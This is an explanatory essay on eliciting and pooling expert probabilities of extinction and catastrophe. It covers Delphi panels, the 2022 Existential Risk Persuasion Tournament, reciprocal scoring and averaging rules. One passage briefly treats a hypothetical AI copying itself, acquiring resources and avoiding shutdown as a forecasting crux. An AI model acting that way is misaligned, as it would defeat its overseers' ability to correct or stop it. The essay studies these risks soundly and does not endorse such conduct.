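A facilitator can also improve an estimate by helping experts think about an event they find implausible. In 2018 the risk researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about "a natural infectious disease that kills 1 billion people". Beard and colleagues, who describe this unpublished work, report that the experts had little practice with probabilities and tended to dispute that such an event could ever happen.

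Manheim pointed out that other kinds of natural event could be catastrophic and challenged the experts to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then asked what properties a disease would need to kill that many people. After working through such scenarios, the experts gave useful answers and agreed reasonably well. Only one still called the event impossible, and that expert now argued that public health measures would always be enough to stop such a pandemic. Other people can dispute that argument, but they would have learned nothing from a flat refusal.

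Manheim asked the sceptics to prove that a billion deaths were impossible, and he had them imagine in detail how the deaths might come about. People tend to judge an event more likely once they have pictured it, so the exercise itself may have produced some of the agreement. A facilitator could test for this by having half the panel first work through ways an outbreak might end early. Manheim never published the results, so other researchers cannot examine how much the experts' answers changed.

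### How a panel can mislead

Panel selection can determine the result of an elicitation. Of the 826 people whose invitations the AI Delphi study could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The study acknowledges that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about their own specialism. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave AI catastrophes by 2030 probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35%, but their threshold was around 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study. The comparison can't show how much of the gap between the estimates is due to the choice of panel.

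Members may also feel pressure to agree. Even when answers are anonymous, a dissenter can see on the histogram that their answer is far from the others, and may move towards them to avoid spoiling the result. Agreement can also grow without anyone changing their mind if dissenters leave between rounds. Suppose eight members of a panel say 1% and two say 30%, for an average of 6.8%. If the two drop out, the average falls to 1%. To detect this, the facilitator can compare the first answers of those who stayed with those of the people who left.

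Open discussion can also drive people apart. Beard and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on groups that move towards extreme positions as they talk, with members coming to identify with a political camp or an academic discipline. IDEA is more exposed to this than Delphi because its members argue face to face or under their own names. Splitting the panel into several groups, as the Great Barrier Reef study did, at least lets the facilitator see whether they all move in the same direction.

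Experts may also fear for their reputations. Manheim's experts gave him answers but refused to let him quote them, because they thought that merely discussing such extreme events could damage their standing. Keeping answers private helps, but experts who expect ridicule may still decline to join a panel.

### Recent uses for AI risk

The 2025 and 2026 studies mostly cover catastrophes well short of extinction, or the steps that might lead to them. In FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that risk would change if language models reached certain scores on capability tests, and if developers or governments added safeguards. Researchers can observe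 those test scores long before any epidemic, so they will know which of the conditional forecasts applies.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a variant of Delphi for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. Such an argument may depend on a claim that the developer would shut the system down within a day if it proved unsafe. Somebody has to estimate how likely the company's executives are to do that, given what they would lose. The proposal allows language models to act as the experts, and notes that the analyst can vary their answers by changing the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. But twenty runs of one model have the same training data and blind spots, so averaging them cannot remove an error that they all make.

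*Scalable Delphi* (2026) also uses language models as panellists, because they cost little and so can answer far more questions and repeat the elicitation as threats change. It tests them on cybersecurity, using three published benchmarks with known answers and existing estimates from two groups of human experts, and on an earlier elicitation about ice sheets. There are no such benchmarks for extinction, so a panel of models could only be compared with panels of people, whose own accuracy on the question is unknown.

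## Persuasion tournaments

Delphi and IDEA let experts revise their answers, and a persuasion tournament also pays them for being right and for changing each other's minds. In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run one on threats to human survival. Ord's *The Precipice* had recently come out, and many people were citing its table of estimates, which rested on one philosopher's judgement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of a large group's beliefs about such risks and found only a conference questionnaire and some scattered reports. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release.

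### How the tournament ran

The tournament began with 169 people. The dropout figures imply that 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, though some accounts reverse these numbers. *Deep Analysis*, in which the language model Claude compares two versions of the tournament paper, quotes the later version as saying that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 19% and 51%, which match 72 of 89 superforecasters (81%) and 39 of 80 experts (49%) finishing.

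More than 500 people expressed interest in taking part. Two analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general, and only about ten were nuclear specialists. The superforecasters had earned their title by forecasting questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election.

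Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, because published statements about AI risk covered harms from annoyance to extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included events that left some people alive, provided they numbered fewer than 5,000. Each participant had to forecast both events for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answer a random selection from 45 questions about nearer or more ordinary developments, such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run.

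The forecasters went through four stages:

1. They answered alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from every field, and revised their answers.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made final changes.

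The forecasters explained their numbers in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the organisers gave the winners cash prizes.

### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers could score a forecast for 2030 by waiting. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the basic version:

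1. The organisers divide skilled forecasters at random into two teams and keep the teams apart.
2. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast.
3. The organisers treat each team's actual median as the outcome that the other team was trying to predict.
4. They score each forecaster on the distance between prediction and outcome.

Suppose the question is the chance of extinction by 2100, and team B's median is 2%. On team A, Ann predicted that this median would be 3% and Bob predicted 20%. Under squared-error scoring, Ann's penalty is (0.03 − 0.02)² = 0.0001 and Bob's is (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.0324, which is 324 times as large. Both can learn their scores within days.

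Bob may still be right about extinction, but the case for the method is that it gives people a reason to look for the right answer. If team B is working hard on the question with the same evidence as team A, Ann's best guess at team B's median is her own best estimate of the truth, and nobody gains by answering differently. But the teams would also score well if they agreed beforehand to say 10%, or if everyone wrote 50% without thinking. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want ground rules that make collusion and low-effort guessing impractical. They call the method a "silver standard", inferior to scoring against real events, and say the two kinds of score are highly correlated on short-run questions.

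The method cannot detect an error that both teams share. Suppose everyone has read a book that puts the risk at 10%, and the true figure is 1%. Both medians are 10%. A forecaster who repeats the book's figure gets a perfect score, while one who has worked out the true figure and predicts it gets a penalty of 0.0081. Knowledge that other people lack helps a forecaster only if those people are likely to acquire it before they answer.

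The tournament used a variant in which participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Bob could therefore keep his 20% and still score well, as long as he knew that hardly anyone agreed with him. The score measures how well someone understands other people's views, so it is only indirect evidence that their own forecast is trustworthy.

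The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with better reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The median superforecaster probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, but 0.088% among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores. This would be a reason to prefer the lower figures if reciprocal scores tracked long-range accuracy, but nobody has shown that they do. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may come partly from knowing one another.

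The scoring rule could produce the same pattern. Suppose the experts' median is 3%. A worried forecaster who assumes that others think as he does might predict 15%, for a penalty of 0.12² = 0.0144. A sceptic making the same assumption might predict 0.5%, for a penalty of 0.025² = 0.0006. The sceptic is off by a factor of six and the worried forecaster by a factor of five, yet the sceptic gets a penalty 23 times smaller, because no prediction can fall below zero. If the organisers score squared errors, worried people will do much worse than sceptics who misjudge others by the same factor. A penalty on the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities would treat them alike.

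### What the two groups forecast

These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | About the same |

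In the rows for a single human cause, "experts" means specialists in that hazard. Both groups considered AI the likeliest cause of extinction.

Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thinks a catastrophe is to end in extinction. The estimate is rough because the ratio of two medians need not equal the median ratio. For AI, it is 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The experts' probability of extinction from AI is eight times the superforecasters', mostly because their probability of an AI catastrophe is almost six times as high. For all causes together, the estimate is 30% for experts and 11% for superforecasters, so the groups differ somewhat more about how catastrophes end than about how likely they are.

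The agreement on the last row interested Karger. If experts in general exaggerated small probabilities, they should have given a higher figure for asteroids and solar flares too. But the agreement may show only that both groups used the same published frequencies of large asteroid impacts, and neither group had comparable data for AI.

The superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently from Ord. They thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, whereas Ord had put the existential risk from engineered pathogens at more than 30 times that from nuclear war. People who gave high figures for one hazard tended to give high figures for the others, so forecasts about AI could partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

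The two groups expected roughly similar progress in AI. The experts' median date for advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about what would follow. Experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the written arguments, the more worried forecasters expected rapid progress to continue, doubted that developers would solve the alignment problem and thought people would give powerful systems more and more control. The less worried expected regulation or technical limits to slow progress.

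Many sceptical arguments were about logistics. Several teams thought it would be extremely hard to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, since isolated tribes and island populations pose no threat to an AI and it would have little reason to hunt them down. These arguments apply to extinction as the tournament defined it, but they carry less weight against permanent disempowerment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had no question about disempowerment, so it has no figure for existential catastrophe as a whole.

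### Four months of argument

In the first, private round, the AI experts estimated the probability of extinction by AI at 6%, and the superforecasters estimated it at 0.5%. By the end, the estimates were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris not to put much weight on the change. It was statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and the experts may have been reacting to growing public attention to AI safety.

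Some exchanges were unproductive. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. In other cases, a forecaster changed their number after someone pointed out a fact they had missed. Overall, he called the persuasion "largely a wash".

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that if the participants had been Bayesians, four months of sharing their best arguments should have brought them closer together. The lack of movement is less surprising if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will ever show they were wrong. They find support for this in the forecasts of the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not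 the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term.

The overestimate is good evidence that the most worried forecasters misjudged their colleagues. The contrast between their near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence of bias. Someone who believes that AI will improve slowly for a decade and then very fast would honestly give ordinary answers for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger similarly says that forecasters at the start of a curve cannot tell whether it is flat or exponential. Sceptics' distant forecasts are also just as hard to check as those of the worried.

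### The check on 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The organisers now count 172 questions in all, presumably because they treat each date as a separate question. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the gap between the best and worst groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

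Both groups badly underestimated AI. Three of the questions concerned scores on benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. A fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

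| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. The four results are not independent, since a single surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, explains them all. Treated as one piece of evidence of typical strength, they should lead an observer who began by trusting both groups equally about AI progress to favour the experts by about three to one. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to 65, and the observer should now trust the experts' view of AI progress 65 times as much.

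The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On all these questions the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate only when change was fast, so the two groups' equal overall accuracy may depend on the mix of questions.

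Participants did much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions favored these rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecaster, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

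The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. But the correlations between accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and forecasts of each long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the near-term questions could do little to show whether the worried or the unworried were right. Karger compared the third of participants most concerned about AI with the third least concerned, and their median answers to these questions were very similar.

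The results on AI progress may still bear on the superforecasters' low figures. In the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median forecast of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a later survey, which defined extinction less precisely, they gave a median of 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The median for the experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. If AI advances keep arriving earlier than the superforecasters expected, then by their own reasoning they should raise their estimate of the risk. The increase is modest, however, and 1% is still well below the experts' 6%.

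### Recruitment, dropout and complaints

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and many of them regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. The experts' higher figures may therefore partly reflect who applied. Karger thinks recruitment could also have biased the results the other way. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were not real.

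Karger is reassured that the experts' figures resemble those from earlier expert surveys. That is weak support, because those surveys may have drawn on similar people and the participants had seen some of the earlier numbers. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, whose own figure was 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's 10% as the most extreme answer they could respectably give. The list cannot explain the whole gap between the experts and the superforecasters, since both groups had access to it and the superforecasters began at 0.5%.

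Half of the experts dropped out, and the organisers kept their forecasts in the relevant analyses. This avoids the false consensus that appears when dissenters leave a panel. But people who left after the first stage never heard the other side's arguments, so if their first answers also count as their last, the data will understate how much the discussion changed minds. For example, if half of a group leaves at 6% and the other half comes down from 6% to 2%, the average falls only to 4%, although everyone who heard the arguments moved by four percentage points.

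Participants had their own explanations for the lack of persuasion. Laird, one of the forecasters, doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another wrote that one early forecast on pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, that replies often came more than a week later, and that teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One superforecaster thought the discussion had stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread it over too many questions. Some participants also complained of teammates who hardly took part, or who rated an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

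In 2024 two reviewers assessed the working paper for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, in *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. According to *Deep Analysis*, they criticized the lack of training for forecasters and confidence intervals that did not properly capture the uncertainty. The Unjournal also suggested that seeing earlier forecasts may have anchored people. The intervals for total extinction risk look narrow, with the upper end only two to five times the lower, but they only show how far the median might move with a different sample of similar people. They don't account for errors that all of those people share.

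The organisers did not respond to the Unjournal in writing. Some changes in the journal version address its concerns, although the journal's own reviewers may have asked for them. The new version compares the tournament with Delphi and says that dropping anonymity after the first stage "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private. This seems to conflict with the view of the participant who wanted smaller teams and a closer connection with teammates. Both could be right if people need to know who they are talking to but would rather keep their forecasts private. The journal version discusses dropout less than the working paper did.

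Karger accepts that the format may have been at fault. The organisers never put people in a room together or told them to spend two hours on a call, and nobody steered pairs towards the source of their disagreement. He and his colleagues tried these things in a second study.

### Sceptics and the concerned group

The second study, which the institute ran in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its 22 participants had strong views on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two subject experts, and a concerned group of eleven subject experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the wider effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the two groups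 read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. That news came from outside the discussions, so the arguments account for only part of even this small change.

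Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, including that people had not engaged with each other. Critics had suggested this about the 2022 tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was enough for anyone to absorb the arguments about AI. The new participants spent far longer on AI alone, and each group could summarise the other's case well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. This is a reasonable reply to criticism of the format, but the study chose people because they disagreed strongly, and they may be harder to persuade than ordinary experts.

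The second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the near future. To test it, participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They already expected a "no", so that answer would barely affect them. To be consistent, it should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is about 0.1%. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding.

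Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering one of the best near-term questions that 22 people found in eight weeks would shrink the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. The sceptics' strongest cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group's were about progress in alignment research. Each group also said that it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds, which could mean that people trust their peers' judgement or that they follow the crowd.

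Longer-term expectations explained much more of the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. This difference in timing fits the groups' near agreement about a wider set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years.

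The remaining explanation was that the groups have different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected humanity to do no better against something more intelligent. Both patterns are real, and no event before 2030 is likely to show which one applies to AI. Some sceptics did not find their own low figures reassuring. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance.

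### Later panels and the questions due in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer work, such as the study of language models and epidemics, concentrates on events that people can check sooner. In 2025 the institute said it was also preparing a panel that would question experts about AI progress repeatedly, a short test for finding promising forecasters, and better methods for eliciting very small probabilities. The panel could show whether people revise their long-run estimates when AI progress surprises them. The 2022 tournament could not, because its participants stopped updating their forecasts when it ended.

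More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Another question is how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will have occurred by then. Both groups said about two, so the answer will do little to show which group forecasts better.

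## Combining the answers into one figure or a range

A survey or tournament produces dozens of probabilities, and most readers want one. To combine them, an analyst has to choose a pooling rule, and for extinction questions the choice can change the result more than tenfold. Suppose five experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 12.7%, the median is 3% and the geometric mean of their odds is 2.7%.

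### Three averages and their assumptions

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. The median is the middle answer when the analyst ranks them. To get the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of experts:

g = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and pooled probability = g / (1 + g)

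The five odds are 0.001, 0.005, 0.031, 0.111 and 1. Their product is 0.000000017, the fifth root of that is 0.028, and odds of 0.028 are a probability of 2.7%.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each rule produces the correct probability. The mean is correct when one of several cases holds and each answer is right for its own case. An analyst who thinks that exactly one of the five experts understands the danger, but has no idea which, should therefore use the mean, 12.7%. The geometric mean of odds is correct when the experts' answers repeat the same evidence, or when every expert overstates or understates the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a factor that cancels out. More loosely, it suits experts who have read the same material and differ because each weighed it a little wrongly. The median suits a group in which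 the analyst suspects that the answers at both ends are mistakes.

The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the analyst combines the answers before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose all five experts learn of an event that is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not, and each doubles their odds. The geometric mean of their new answers is 5.3%, which is also what the analyst would get by doubling the odds of the old pooled figure. The arithmetic mean of the new answers is 18.4%, but doubling the odds of the old mean, 12.7%, gives 22.6%.

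When a question has several mutually exclusive answers, the mean keeps their probabilities adding up to 100%, while the geometric mean of odds can fail to. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives each outcome a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. An analyst can rescale the geometric figures to add up to 100%, but then the pooled probability of one outcome depends on whether the survey asked about the others. This matters when a survey asks separately about extinction from AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

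### Extreme answers and zeros

The three averages respond very differently to a change in a single answer:

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 3% | 2.7% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 20.7% | 3% | 4.2% |
| The 0.1% becomes one in a billion | 12.7% | 3% | 0.18% |
| The 0.1% becomes zero | 12.7% | 3% | 0% |
| The analyst drops the zero | 15.9% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

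The highest answer largely determines the mean. The expert at 50% contributes 10 of the 12.7 percentage points, so the mean cannot fall below 10% unless that expert changes their answer. People who use the probability to calculate expected losses often want the highest answer to have this influence, because a one-in-five chance that the worried expert is right is serious even if everyone else says zero. But it can also give absurd results. In a comment under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The mean is one in 100, which would make the ticket look well worth buying.

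A single expert's tiny estimate can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero. A large drop is appropriate if that expert has excellent evidence, but not if they typed a string of zeros to mean "no". For extinction, the analyst can rarely tell which is the case, because nobody has a track record of judging one-in-a-billion risks.

The problem is worst with zeros, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. If the analyst replaces the zero with a small number, the result depends heavily on which number they choose. Entering one in a million for the expert who said zero gives a pooled figure of 0.7%, while entering one in a quadrillion gives 0.011%. Dropping that expert, who was the least worried of the five, raises the figure from the original 2.7% to 6.1%. An organiser can avoid these problems by asking anyone who answers zero for the smallest number they would defend.

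### Extremising

All three averages lie between the lowest and highest answers. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that the right figure often lies outside that range. If several forecasters each say 90% based on different evidence, the group has more evidence than any member, so the pooled figure should be above 90%. Every average gives exactly 90%. If two of the forecasters started at 50% and independent evidence moved each to 90%, their odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%.

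*Extremising* corrects for this by pushing the pooled figure away from 50%. The analyst raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, the five experts' 2.7% falls to 0.47%.

Pushing away from 50% makes sense only if the forecasters would have said 50% before they saw any evidence. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the correction should raise the 30%, whereas the usual method lowers it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) likewise defines extremising as a move away from the forecast that someone would make on prior information alone. If b stands for the odds on that prior information, the general formula is

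extremised odds = b × (g / b)^d

Setting b to 1, the odds for 50%, gives the usual method. There is no agreed value of b for extinction. If the five experts would have said 0.1% without any specific evidence, their pooled 2.7% is far above their starting point, and extremising with d = 1.5 raises it to 13%. With b = 1, the same answers and the same d give 0.47%. The result therefore depends on a starting point that no survey asks for.

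The value of d is also uncertain. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in a model where forecasters hold different information, extremising slightly is more likely to help than to harm. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that extremising can beat plain averaging in the worst case if each additional expert adds less information than the one before. The best d in that setting approaches 1.73 as the group grows. The proof concerns forecasts of quantities and does not cover the odds of a yes-or-no event.

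### Overlapping sources

Extremising assumes that the experts know different things. Experts on extinction have often read the same books and each other's estimates, so an analyst who multiplies their odds or moves them further from even odds counts the shared evidence several times.

Overlap also makes ordinary averaging less effective. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, averaging n experts reduces random error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts would. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 80 is equivalent to about 3.2 independent experts, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 3.4.

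The opposite problem is that experts can know more than their answers show. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, who each see only their own card, and the highest card wins. An analyst asks the first two players for the chance that the third will win, and each says 50%. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, but any average of the two answers is 50%.

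Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, cite an earlier proof that, under natural assumptions, no method of combining forecasts alone is guaranteed to beat following one expert at random. They show that an analyst can do much better by asking experts further questions, with the error falling in proportion to the number of questions. In the card game, asking one player which card they hold would immediately narrow the possibilities. A survey that collects only percentages provides no such information, but the written reasons in a Delphi study or a tournament at least show which experts rely on the same argument.

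### Pooling the parts or pooling the whole

When a survey breaks extinction into steps, as Carlsmith did with his six premises, the analyst can pool each step and multiply the results, or multiply each expert's own answers and pool the products. The two procedures can disagree badly. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that very capable AI arrives this century and the chance that it then causes extinction:

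| Expert | AI arrives | Extinction, if it arrives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cai | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the median answers to the two steps gives 25%, but multiplying each pair of answers first and then taking the median gives 9%. Multiplying the medians can also give a figure that is too low. If the three pairs of answers were 100% and 20%, 20% and 100%, and 20% and 20%, it would give 4%, while the median product would be 20%.

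The mean has the same weakness unless experts' answers to the steps are unrelated. In the table, multiplying the mean answers for each step gives 25%, while multiplying each expert's own answers and then averaging the products gives 14%. The second method is safer because it preserves the link between a person's answers. Ben, for example, thinks AI of this kind would probably kill everyone but probably will not arrive. The two medians may describe a combination of views that nobody on the panel holds. An analyst cannot check the link when different people answer each step, as when the chance of a catastrophe comes from one survey and the chance of no recovery from another.

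### The 2022 tournament

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, applied the rules to the individual forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with experts and superforecasters together. He converted each forecast for 2100 into a constant risk per year, left out answers of exactly zero, and got these figures:

| Extinction from | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Highest ÷ lowest |
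|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 12 |
| AI | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.00548% | 22 |
| Nuclear war | 0.0208% | 0.00128% | 0.000937% | 22 |
| Causes outside human control, except diseases | 0.00840% | 0.0000641% | 0.0000469% | 179 |

Compounded over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the three figures for AI come to 8.9%, 1.0% and 0.43%. AI's share of the total risk is 73% by the mean, 45% by the median and 40% by the geometric mean.

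One answer explains much of the last row. The highest forecast, 0.885% per year or about 50% by 2100, accounts for roughly 70% of the mean but has little effect on the median. A 50% chance that asteroids, volcanoes or similar events will wipe out humanity this century is so far from the geological record that the forecaster may have misread the question.

Converting to yearly risks before averaging also raises the mean. The five experts' yearly risks average 0.213%, which compounds to 15.3% by 2100, compared with 12.7% from averaging their probabilities directly. The mean rises because a 50% probability is five times a 10% probability but converts to 6.6 times the yearly risk. Grilo's medians don't have this problem because conversion doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

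Five of 157 forecasters gave a probability of exactly zero for extinction from any cause, seven of 163 for extinction from AI and ten of 161 for extinction from nuclear war. Superforecasters gave all five zeros for any cause and six of the seven for AI. Grilo calls a probability of zero unreasonable but supposes that these forecasters meant an extremely small number. Leaving them out therefore removes some of the most sceptical people in the data.

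Grilo finds that a forecaster's optimism or pessimism matters far more than the pooling rule. For AI, the forecast at the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the one at the 5th, while the highest average is 22 times the lowest. The rule still matters because analysts choose it, whereas they do not choose among forecasters in the same way. Two analysts applying different rules to the same data could publish 8.9% and 0.43%, which would give readers quite different impressions of the risk.

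titotal plotted the same data and found an even wider range at the extremes. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, not counting zeros. Most of the 29 AI experts fell between one in a thousand and near certainty. The spread was wider for earlier dates, and so was the gap between the groups. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 36 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The two groups thus look most alike at the date that people quote most often.

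Part of the spread may arise because people find it hard to put numbers on very small probabilities. Two people who both think extinction by 2030 is absurd could easily answer 0.001% and 0.0000001%, and the geometric mean would treat the difference as a large disagreement.

### Evidence from resolved questions

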